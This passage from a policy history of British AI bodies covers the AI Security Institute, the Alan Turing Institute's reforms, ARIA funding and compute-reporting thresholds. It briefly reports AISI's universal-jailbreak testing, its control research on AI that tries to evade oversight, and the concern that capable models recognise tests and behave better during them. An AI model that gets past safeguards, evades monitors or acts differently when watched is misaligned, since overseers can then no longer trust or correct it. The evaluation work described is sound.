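Sunak's and Starmer's ministers did not follow the advice on leadership. AISI's founding director was Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who had run the taskforce. Adam Beaumont, who replaced him in October 2025, came closer to what was recommended. He had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ and, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, had led an AI research laboratory. But he ran AISI only temporarily and returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

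Henry de Zoete then became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had founded a company that helped households with their energy bills. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* adds that he was Sunak's AI adviser and led the creation of AISI. He knows Whitehall and the institute well, but he has not run an AI laboratory.

The senior researchers did come from such laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist until 2026, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. This arrangement seems to have worked. A director who can get money and decisions from ministers may be more useful to a body inside government than another excellent scientist. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted a scientist at the top partly because they expected the laboratory to be outside the normal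 Whitehall system, so its director would need those skills less.

AISI never received ARIA's legal freedoms. Irving (2026) writes in *Reflections on AISI* that government friction has still fallen in many ways, because officials give more freedom to teams that produce results. That freedom is easier to take away than a statutory exemption, because a new minister or permanent secretary could withdraw it without asking Parliament.

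AISI's programme includes almost no search for alternative algorithms. AISI has raised more than £15 million for outside research, but the subjects it lists concern whether the models that companies already build resist misuse, follow instructions and stay under human control. The nearest British equivalent to a search for alternatives is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with £59 million for mathematical methods of guaranteeing that an AI system will behave safely. The state therefore funds both kinds of work, but in separate bodies and on a small scale.

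### What AISI's tests have found

In one such test, of cyber skills, AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over only by completing 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert well over ten hours. AI models then attempted the task alone, with a fixed limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 10 million tokens, an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Two months later an early version of Mythos became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts.

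The simulated network had no security team watching for intruders, so the result does not show that Mythos could take over a well-defended company. The comparison between models is more informative because every model faced the same network. It showed ministers how quickly this ability was growing, which the companies' separate tests could not have done because they use different tasks and conditions.

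The same research showed that a test with too small a computing budget can easily make a model look safer than it is. When AISI's staff raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million, models completed up to 59 per cent more steps. In July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI told developers and policymakers to take the computing budget into account whenever they read such results, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". This supports the red line on resources better than anything in the June report. Testing is still much cheaper than building, but its cost rises as models become able to work for longer.

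AISI also tries to break the safeguards that companies put on their models. Its specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets a model to answer a range of harmful requests that it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The specialists needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The safeguards had become a serious obstacle to amateurs, but the specialists still got past them in every system they tested.

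Some of this work can be done without a company's permission. In a study of persuasion published in 2025, researchers from AISI and several universities had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how much each conversation changed people's opinions. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions to the model by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company that sells chatbots has little reason to pay for such a study or to publish unwelcome results.

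AISI has had some influence on what companies do. When its staff began research on "control" (ways to keep an AI system in check even if it tries to evade oversight), no developer had such defences. AISI's researchers had to invent defences and then attack them, in games between two teams. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of this kind. He does not claim that AISI caused the change, and both companies had their own researchers working on the problem.

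Irving also changed his mind about where safety research belongs. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of it was better done inside AI companies, which have the largest models and full access to their workings. He now calls this "a bad take". Some experiments need that access, but he thinks company researchers consider a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. The same reasoning was behind Sentinel's "plurality of research endeavours". However, Irving means different ways of making present systems safe, while Macon-Cooney and colleagues hoped partly to replace those systems.

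### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that DSIT wanted the name to reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, so critics saw the new name as part of a retreat from safety. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the institute's work was a defence of "our democratic way of life".

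The name changed more than the research did. In 2023 AISI had planned to test models for bias and discrimination, and Kyle said it would no longer focus on bias. But it kept its work on loss of human control, which had been central to the Sentinel proposal, and in 2026 it still listed alignment, control and human influence among its research areas. The new name also let ministers justify the budget on security grounds, without relying on a belief in superintelligence.

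The new name raised doubts abroad. Other countries had begun to set up their own institutes, and in November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* asked what would happen to the network, and to Britain's new research agreement with Singapore, if the network's leading members stopped talking about safety. The network continued, but in December 2025 it also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

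In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that AISI would move into the Prime Minister's office as part of Burnham's reorganisation. In September Leung became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 29 November AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Number 10 published the letter the next day, when Burnham gave his warning about AI that improves itself.

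Blair and Hague had wanted their taskforce to be this close to power, but they wanted Sentinel to have independence like ARIA's. Scientists in the Prime Minister's office can get an urgent finding to the right person within hours. They may find it harder to publish one that embarrasses the government, for instance that a model departments already use is easy to manipulate. AISI also has no statute to protect it, so a Prime Minister who lost interest could move or close it as easily as Burnham moved it.

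### The weakness of voluntary access

AISI still cannot make a company hand over a model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, objects that AISI's evaluations are voluntary and calls for an international ban on superintelligence. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues more narrowly that some dangers come from the model itself, so only its developer can remove them, and that in extreme cases the answer may be to stop a developer from building the model at all. AISI might discover such a danger but could only warn the company and ministers.

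A company that cooperates voluntarily can send its model late, limit what testers see or stop sharing when a rival gains ground. AISI can examine the internal workings of open-weight models, but the strongest models are closed. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had asked for code and other details because answers to test questions reveal only part of what a model may do. Access to these matters more as models improve, since a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

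Compulsion would also be difficult because most of the companies are American. Britain could require tests before a model goes on sale there, but it accounts for only a little over 3 per cent of the world economy. A company might release the model there later, or not at all, and AISI would lose the early access that makes its work useful. Macon-Cooney and colleagues recognised this and made their proposed legal duties depend on international support. TBI's later paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, was also cautious, recommending a narrow bill that built on the companies' existing promises.

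Experience since 2024 suggests that companies cooperate when they get something in return. DSIT pointed out in 2023 that only governments can run some national security tests, because they require secret knowledge. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a weapon needs people who know how such weapons work, and it cannot easily hire them. This gives AISI some bargaining power, at least when companies themselves want to avoid the danger being tested for, but much less when, for example, a finding would delay a profitable release.

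AISI depends on the companies in other ways. It recruits from them, and Amazon and Anthropic are among the backers of its main grant programme for alignment research. There is no sign that these ties have softened its published results, which include successful attacks on every safeguard it has tested. But outsiders cannot see what AISI decides not to publish, or how hard it presses a company that refuses a request.

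Supporters of AISI sometimes claim too much for it. Cavanaugh and Singer write that an AI assurance industry, whose firms check that AI products are reliable and lawful, has "spun up around AISI" and employs more than 12,500 people. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had predicted that Sentinel would stimulate such an industry. But the estimate of about 12,500 jobs comes from a government study of November 2024, when AISI was one year old. Most of the firms in the study did not specialise in AI assurance, and many had existed for years. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) makes the more modest and more plausible claim that AISI gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy".

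### Whether "CERN for AI" is a sound comparison

CERN exists because no European country wanted to pay alone for the machines that particle physicists needed. Its members share the cost roughly according to their national income, and scientists from all of them use the results. The comparison with AI works best for cost, because frontier research has become too expensive for universities and most governments, and countries can afford more by pooling their money.

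CERN and Sentinel are otherwise very different. CERN has no commercial rivals, whereas a public AI laboratory would compete with some of the richest companies in the world for staff and chips. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and forbids military work. Sentinel would have had to keep some tests secret and guard dangerous models from hostile states, and secrets are harder to keep in a laboratory with many member countries. International scientific projects can also be slow. The members of ITER, the international fusion project, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to start in 2034. An AI laboratory that took that long to start would miss many generations of models.

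The phrase also suggests a laboratory that builds frontier AI, whereas Sentinel would have given its members knowledge of other people's models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes something much closer to CERN. It argues that "bridge powers", countries other than the two AI superpowers, could jointly produce their own frontier models, and need to do so to protect their sovereignty and security. That plan would cost far more than £1 billion a year.

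The IAEA is a better comparison for the regulator that Macon-Cooney and colleagues hoped to see, but it shows why five years was optimistic. The agency dates from 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and the treaty behind most of its inspections did not take effect until 1970. Its inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to make and leave physical traces. Anyone who has a copy of an AI model can duplicate it in hours, so AI inspectors would probably have to watch the large computers used for training, which are much harder to hide than a copied model.

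The arrangements Britain has helped to build do not closely resemble either organisation. The network's institutes compare methods and sometimes test models together, but each country keeps its own staff and access agreements. AISI also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, for which Yoshua Bengio leads more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over thirty governments. Like the UN's climate panel, the experts summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. These arrangements have cost little and started quickly because no government had to give up any authority.

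The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where scientists analyse samples that inspectors collect at nuclear sites. These laboratories are probably the closest precedent for Sentinel, since their research directly supports inspection. Treaties oblige governments to let the inspectors in, so the laboratories have a reliable supply of samples, whereas AISI's scientists still have to ask companies for access to their models.

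## The proposals to reform public AI research, starting with the Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute in London, when the June report proposed Sentinel. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the government to wind down the institute's AI work and give the money to the new laboratory. Sunak's ministers did not do this, and nine months later they promised the institute another £100 million.

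### A national institute run by universities

George Osborne, then chancellor, announced the institute in the 2014 Budget with £42 million over five years for data science. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, founded it in 2015 with University College London and the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick. According to The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*, it added AI to its remit in 2017 on the government's recommendation, and eight more universities joined in 2018.

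The fullest account of how the Alan Turing Institute worked comes from a critic, the technology writer Alex Chalmers, in the essay *How not to build an AI Institute*, which Muffett (2025) reposted. Chalmers interviewed current and former staff and left most of them unnamed. Academics who became Turing fellows kept their main jobs at their universities and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. One former employee called them "a set of sole traders". The founding universities paid into the institute and competed for its grants, so they were both owners and suppliers. In 2019 they put in £5 million and got back £9.8 million, while the newer members put in £8 million and got back less than £4 million.

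The Alan Turing Institute's research was varied. Its strategy of March 2023, *Turing 2.0*, listed guidance on AI ethics for the public sector, forecasts of Arctic sea ice, a method for predicting dementia and data analysis for the Covid-19 response. The institute also worked for companies, forecasting demand for British Airways flights and improving game recommendations for Samsung. Chalmers did not doubt the quality of this work but asked why a national institute was doing it. A former official told him that one piece of Covid analysis had taken the institute 18 months when a competent team could have finished it in one month.

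### The evidence for closing its AI work

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI. Their main citation was an article from the data science and AI section of the Royal Statistical Society, in which Martin Goodson, then of the society, called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". Many people in British AI companies agreed with him, but his opinion, however well informed, does not demonstrate that the institute had failed in this way.

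Macon-Cooney and colleagues anticipated the excuse that the institute was short of money by pointing to two organisations that had done more with low budgets. One, EleutherAI, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online, and within two years it had released a language model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for anyone to download. This is a fair criticism of a national institute whose remit had included AI for three years before EleutherAI existed. But companies lent EleutherAI the computers, so its budget understates what the work cost.

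The comparison with Mila, the Montreal institute, is weaker. It rested on a count of highly cited papers that one of the report's authors had helped compile, and the report acknowledged in a footnote that such measures have "significant limitations". An important one here is that a Turing fellow employed by Oxford may publish as an Oxford academic, so such a count can credit the university with the paper. Mila also had Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on neural networks for decades when few others did, and better management of the Turing could not have given Britain a researcher like him.

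British universities had the same problem. Times Higher Education noted an analysis in which Google DeepMind accounted for the vast majority of the top AI papers by researchers in Britain in 2020. Chalmers blamed senior computer scientists, many of whom had made their careers in other branches of AI and doubted that neural networks would keep improving with size. If he is right, almost any institute that relied on those universities for its scientists would have missed the shift to large neural networks.

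Macon-Cooney and colleagues also complained that the latest AI strategies of the institute, Cambridge and the government made "little to no mention" of large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI). They were right about the institute. Chalmers found a single reference to large language models in the 66 pages of *Turing 2.0*, in a passage that names GPT-3 and ChatGPT and praises their versatility. The complaint fits the government's National AI Strategy of 2021 less well, because ministers wrote there that they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously. Counting mentions is a crude test, but it is striking that a national AI institute published a strategy four months after ChatGPT's release and planned almost nothing around large language models.

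### What the remedy would have achieved

The June report would have left the institute with its work on "digital twins". These are computer models of physical systems, such as bridges or jet engines, that take in measurements from the real thing so that engineers can test changes on the model first. The institute was strong in this field, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, paid for most of the programme. But engineers increasingly build digital twins with machine learning, so it isn't clear how anyone would have separated that work from the institute's "AI functions".

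The proposal would also have raised very little money. Even the 2024 settlement gave the institute only about £20 million a year for all its work. Moving all of it to Sentinel would have covered 2 per cent of the £1 billion a year that Macon-Cooney and colleagues used as a yardstick. Their stated reason for starting afresh was the scale of the staff changes that modern AI required. This is the better argument, because a new laboratory can hire the people it wants at once, without first having to persuade or dismiss existing staff.

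### The institute's reply

Adrian Smith, the institute's director, dismissed the report's comments and argued that the government needed a trusted adviser on AI more than ever, that the institute could draw on experts from across the country, and that ministers should now fund research properly. He later listed the briefings, training sessions and roundtables the institute had held for officials. These services were useful but did not address the complaint, which was about research.

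Two of his senior scientists, Girolami and Wooldridge (2023), made a better case that July. In *A sovereign AI capability for the UK*, they wrote that British universities did not "remotely" have the resources to build foundation models. They estimated that a British equivalent of ChatGPT would take about 100 highly paid researchers and developers at least 18 months and cost more than the taskforce's £100 million. On these figures, nobody could reasonably have expected the institute to produce one. But it could have studied other people's models or trained small ones, as EleutherAI did.

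Michael Wooldridge, who directed the institute's fundamental AI research, also defended it against the charge that it had missed language models, saying that "hindsight is a wonderful thing". Chalmers replied that British newspapers had reported in 2019 on OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model. Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth had covered such models in their annual report that same year, and Hogarth was running the government's taskforce by the time of this argument.

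After ChatGPT appeared, the institute held a symposium on large language models on 23 February 2023, the day after Blair and Hague's first report. About 350 people came, and BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023) said they seemed to be "the entire UK machine learning research community". The institute's network also included people who understood the new methods well. Yarin Gal, whom Hogarth recruited from Oxford as the taskforce's research director, was a Turing fellow, though the institute had apparently not found a comparable role for him.

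### More money and a critical review

Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, gave the institute its £100 million over five years in the Budget of March 2024. The government also kept funding university research on AI. In 2023 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, had put £31 million into Responsible AI, a programme led by the University of Southampton. Sunak's ministers had in effect taken half of the advice, since they created a new body for frontier AI, AISI, but did not reform the institute.

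EPSRC published an independent review of the institute a few weeks after the Budget. The reviewers found clear value in its work and recommended five more years of funding, but they called its governance a "hindrance", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). Research Live's *Reforms needed at The Alan Turing Institute, finds review* (2024) reported that the institute would have to reform to keep its funding at that level. Jean Innes, who had succeeded Smith as chief executive, replied in the review, EPSRC (2024), that the institute had already rewritten its constitution to become "a truly national institute".

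In the June report, Macon-Cooney and colleagues criticised the institute for employing the wrong experts, while the reviewers thought the wrong people controlled it. The two faults are connected, because a board on which five universities hold most of the seats is unlikely to replace those universities' professors. In slides from Cambridge, *Ten years of Turing* (2025), an insider traces the trouble to the institute's original set-up, calling it "daft", exclusive and fragmented. The insider also says that "noisy side channels from government" undermined the independence of the research.

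### Ministers' demand for defence work

By the spring of 2025 the institute was preparing large redundancies and planned to cut a quarter of its research projects, and many staff were openly rebelling against their managers. In July Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute telling it to concentrate on defence and national security. Chalmers, writing in UnHerd that August, took the letter as an instruction to close the vast majority of the institute's programmes. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had gone further in July and wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

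There were reasons to choose defence. Chalmers was critical of the rest of the institute but considered its defence and security programme a success. The programme had its own team and research agenda, and its studies engaged with frontier AI. A researcher at Google DeepMind called its security centre "the best bit of Turing". A public body also has an advantage in work that requires secret information, which is one reason AISI has been useful to companies.

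The institute agreed to do more for defence, but its leaders also promised to continue "high-impact work in environment and healthcare", Times Higher Education reported in *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. Staff alleged a "toxic internal culture" in a complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates the institute. Innes resigned in September. At a staff meeting afterwards, managers allegedly said that ministers were not interested in research on digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*.

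Ministers were inconsistent about how far they controlled the institute. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records two answers that Lord Vallance, then science minister, gave in Parliament that September. In the first, he said UKRI had not investigated an anonymous whistleblower's complaint but had passed it to the institute, "an independent organisation" responsible for handling such complaints itself. In the second, two days later, he cited Kyle's letter and said the institute needed to move from a broad portfolio of projects to "a more focused model". The institute is legally independent but depends on public money, and Kyle's letter showed how little its legal status protected it. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had wanted ARIA-like freedoms for Sentinel partly to prevent this kind of interference.

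In October 2025 the institute announced a new programme in defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. Horton (2025), in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*, called it a major strategic shift, but it did not satisfy the institute's funder. In April 2026 a second panel, in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, acknowledged "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and a plan by September. It also told the institute to reinstate external scientific advice, which had evidently lapsed during the upheaval. Research Live reported in *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'* that Doug Gurr, who had chaired the institute throughout the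 dispute, left that month to chair the competition regulator. A new chief executive was about to start.

The latest assessment of the institute is more favourable. On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" after a "torrid period".

### A return to language models

The Alan Turing Institute still does AI research, although Blair and Hague wanted it to stop. In October 2026 it advertised for someone to lead work on British language models, which would carry out a version of their first proposal. In the advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, the institute warns that relying on foreign models "risks ceding control" over security and national priorities. Blair and Hague made much the same argument in February 2023.

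The plan is much more modest than Blair and Hague's. The new team would train medium-sized models, adapt existing ones and compress them to run on small devices, including in classified settings. This is a sensible niche, since a soldier or an intelligence analyst often cannot send questions to a server in another country. Recruitment may be harder, because the post pays £96,000 to £115,000 and frontier companies pay people with such experience several times as much.

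The advertisement also suggests that the argument over the institute's purpose isn't quite settled. It lists environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research as mission areas, although UKRI's reviewers asked for a single mission. Health, which was part of the programme a year earlier, is not listed.

### ARIA's budget

Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted at least £2 billion a year for the research funder ARIA throughout the next Parliament. They expected ARIA to underspend while it was starting up, but thought its budget was far too small to matter strategically. They did not want to reserve the money for AI, because the point of ARIA was its freedom to choose its own subjects, but they thought its leaders were "highly likely" to choose AI.

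ARIA's original budget was £800 million for its first few years. Labour's 2025 spending review promised roughly £1 billion for the following four, or about £250 million a year, which is an eighth of what the report requested. ARIA has spent some of its money on AI, including £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme and £42 million for research on cheaper AI hardware. It has also funded work on crops, the brain and cooling the climate, so the prediction about its leaders was only partly right.

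Spending on AI safety is smaller still. AISI's £66 million a year plus one year of Safeguarded AI funding comes to about £80 million, if ARIA spreads that funding evenly over four years. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even if AISI spent all of that in one year, the total would be about £200 million, a fifth of the £1 billion proposed as a yardstick for Sentinel alone.

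### The Disruptive Innovation Laboratories

The remaining proposal was a set of Disruptive Innovation Laboratories, which would combine AI with 15 other disciplines and have core funding to match that of their best foreign competitors. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted discovery and invention to happen in the same place, as at Bell Labs, the American telephone laboratory where the transistor was invented. As an example of what the laboratories might do, they described the designer Bret Victor's experiments in turning whole rooms into shared computers. They also proposed two-year "polymath fellowships", in which a biologist, for example, could learn AI from the beginning. They gave no total cost, though 15 well-funded laboratories would have been very expensive.

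The reasoning behind the proposals was close to the Alan Turing Institute's own. In *Turing 2.0*, the Turing argued that a national institute could take on problems too large for universities and too long-term for loose networks, and cited a 2022 paper by the Tony Blair Institute in support. Three months later, the Tony Blair Institute recommended winding down the Turing's AI work. The Turing's history is a warning for the proposed laboratories, because it too was meant to bring disciplines together. To turn out differently, the laboratories would have needed full-time staff and a single employer, which Bell Labs had and the Turing mostly lacked.

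Neither Sunak's government nor its successors built the network. The closest equivalent to one of its laboratories is a national AI Biosecurity Lab, for which the government promised £100 million in October 2026. It would combine AI with one other discipline, biology, to protect against biological threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million in resources. The two companies could therefore contribute twice as much as the state, in a field where the state may need to judge whether their models are dangerous.

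## The proposals for compute rules, a regulator and international agreements

Macon-Cooney and colleagues did not expect research alone to make AI safe, so in the June report they also proposed rules for anyone using very large amounts of computing power, a British AI regulator working with Sentinel, and agreements with other countries, including China. Britain has since hosted the first global summit on AI safety, but in December 2026 it still had no general law on frontier AI and no AI regulator.

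### Promote, restrict, monitor

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling access to computing power. It appeals to governments because the large computers used for training are much harder to hide than an algorithm or a finished model, and very few companies can make the chips.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues divided compute governance into three forms. Governments can promote AI work by giving compute to people who lack it, restrict it by letting only certain groups use large amounts, and monitor it by tracking where the compute goes. Sunak's government had already chosen to promote, by planning the AIRR. Two research organisations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had complained that the Future of Compute Review paid too little attention to governing how people used the new machines. Macon-Cooney and colleagues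 agreed, and made three proposals:

- Researchers who wanted more of the AIRR's computing power would face more outside scrutiny and have to show that they would use it responsibly. CLTR had suggested this in its evidence to the review.
- Cloud companies would check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of compute for AI. They might also compare those customers with blacklists and ask whether the work could contribute to human-rights abuses.
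- AI laboratories would report training runs above a threshold, such as the amount of compute used for GPT-4. Companies that supplied computers for running finished models on a large scale would report too.

The identity checks came from a joint proposal by CLTR, GovAI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and OpenAI. The four organisations compared the checks to those that banks make to prevent money laundering. They expected the checks to affect only "a handful of customers", which would have included OpenAI, since it rents its computers from Microsoft.

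Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that laboratories should be "required or encouraged" to report, leaving open whether reporting would be mandatory. They also asked the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies, to explore the tiers of access, although it has no special knowledge of dangerous AI.

### One developer under all three rules

A start-up in Leeds that wanted to train a language model for engineers might begin by asking to use 200 H100-type chips on the AIRR for 30 days. At 35 per cent of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, around a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. That is a large request for a public machine, so under the tiered system the start-up would have to do more than a student asking for one chip. Macon-Cooney and colleagues did not list the requirements, which could include a plan for testing the model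 or an outside reviewer's opinion on possible misuse.

The small model works, and investors pay for a much larger one. The start-up rents 20,000 H100s from a commercial cloud company for 60 days, for about $58 million if each chip costs $2 an hour. Before switching the chips on, the cloud company checks who owns the start-up, where the money comes from and whether anyone behind it is on a blacklist, and it can refuse the order.

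The larger run takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice as many as GPT-4's, so the start-up must also report it to the government. Macon-Cooney and colleagues did not say whether it would do so before or after training. The timing matters a lot, because only a report made beforehand gives officials time to ask questions before the model exists. Once millions of people use the finished model, the company whose computers run it would report as well.

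A less honest start-up could divide the work between two cloud companies. Each would see a job of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly smaller than GPT-4's. Training across two sites is possible but slower, because the chips must constantly exchange results. The start-up would still have to report the whole run, so each kind of monitoring partly makes up for the other's gaps.

Identity checks would not cover a company that owns its data centres, as Google and xAI do, because it has no cloud supplier to check it. Britain also could not easily impose the checks on a cloud company in Texas. The tiers of access would affect only people who needed the state's computers, which excludes the companies most able to build dangerous systems. Of the three rules, reporting by the developer itself would have covered the most important cases.

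### Reporting thresholds in Europe and the United States

Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought Britain could lead on compute governance because no country yet had a comprehensive approach to it. Other governments soon adopted their own compute thresholds.

| | Threshold, in operations | Compared with GPT-4 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 report | About 2 × 10²⁵ | The same | Britain has not adopted it |
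| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Half | Law since August 2024, with duties from August 2025 |
| President Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | Five times | Signed in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, explains that EU negotiators had mostly planned to regulate uses of AI, and added the European threshold late, when they saw that a few very large models might dominate the market. A developer must now notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk", so its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

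Biden's order required American developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. His officials also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which was close to the June report's second rule. They had not finalised the proposal when he left office. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president. California has since used the same threshold in a state law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

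A fixed threshold becomes less useful with time. Macon-Cooney and colleagues estimated that even if computing costs only halved every two years, training a given model would be 32 times cheaper after a decade. A run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $3 million by 2033. Thousands of companies could afford that, so a rule meant for a handful of them would burden many. If officials raised the threshold to avoid this, they would no longer be told about the kinds of models that had worried them a few years earlier.

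Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they allow capable models to fall below the thresholds. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 after a training run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, below all three thresholds in the table. Compute is therefore a poor measure of danger, though it is a good first filter for deciding which models to examine. The June report's request for information about running models, as well as training them, has held up better, because models now achieve much more when given more compute after training, as AISI found in its cyber tests.

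### A position between Brussels and Washington

Macon-Cooney and colleagues disliked both the EU and US approaches to regulating AI. In June 2023 the EU was completing a single law for AI in every sector, with stricter duties for riskier uses. The United States left detailed rules to the agencies for each sector and relied on voluntary guidance for the rest.

Blair and Hague objected that the EU's rules would protect large companies. They cited a letter in which LAION, a group that builds open datasets and models, warned the European Parliament that "one-size-fits-all" duties would hurt open-source developers and academics. Volunteer projects usually can't hire lawyers to deal with such duties, as large companies can. They also predicted that excessive regulation would slow Europe's growth and make it a less important market.

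They worried that the American government had too little expertise. It spent $42 billion in today's money on NASA in a single year at the height of the space race, but only $1.73 billion on AI research outside defence in 2022. A government with too little expertise has to rely on companies' experts when it sets standards for those companies.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to have lighter rules than the EU and a more knowledgeable regulator than the United States. They proposed that Britain diverge from EU law but let British companies choose to have their models assessed against EU standards so that they could export them. In the near term, Britain would stay broadly in line with American standards while recruiting partners for Sentinel. In the medium term, it would create an AI regulator alongside the laboratory, and might then move away from the American position as its own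 knowledge grew.

The order made sense, because a regulator set up in 2023 would have had few reliable tests to apply. But a British law that followed American standards would have needed rewriting twice within 20 months, first when Biden introduced compulsory reporting and again when Trump removed it. The proposal on exports would also have given companies less freedom than it appears to, because anyone who sells an AI model in the EU has to follow EU law there.

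At an event that summer, recorded in Chatham House's *Global AI Governance*, Blair said that Britain could lead on regulation but could not "come up with its own thing and just insulate itself". He said it would need close partnerships with the United States and the EU.

### The white paper and existing regulators

Sunak's government had set out its own approach in a white paper in March 2023. Ministers decided to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The financial regulator would deal with AI in banks, for example, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. All regulators would follow five common principles, including fairness and safety, but ministers gave them no new legal powers to enforce these.

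The white paper's approach has the advantage of using regulators' existing knowledge. A medical regulator, for example, knows what a wrong diagnosis can do to a patient, which a general AI regulator would have to learn. But the approach leaves nobody in charge of a general-purpose model before someone puts it to a particular use. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, explained the difficulty at the Chatham House event by comparing a foundation model to the engine of a car. He said a car with an unsafe engine cannot be safe, though much else in the car matters too.

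Ministers knew about the gap. They wrote that foundation models needed "careful attention" but that specific rules would be premature and might stifle innovation. Ritchie and colleagues record that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired a Lords inquiry into AI, called the result "toothless exhortation".

Sunak defended the delay in a speech at the Royal Society shortly before the Bletchley summit. He accepted that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had also accepted that the government did not fully understand AI, but they thought that Britain could not wait until it did, and that officials should develop the rules and the science together.

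In their February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, ministers moved some way towards the June report's position. They predicted that "all jurisdictions will, in time, want to place targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable general-purpose systems. For the time being, they kept to the existing regulators and allocated £10 million to improve those regulators' AI skills. CLTR replied that waiting also had drawbacks, because harms would continue and other countries would set the terms of regulation.

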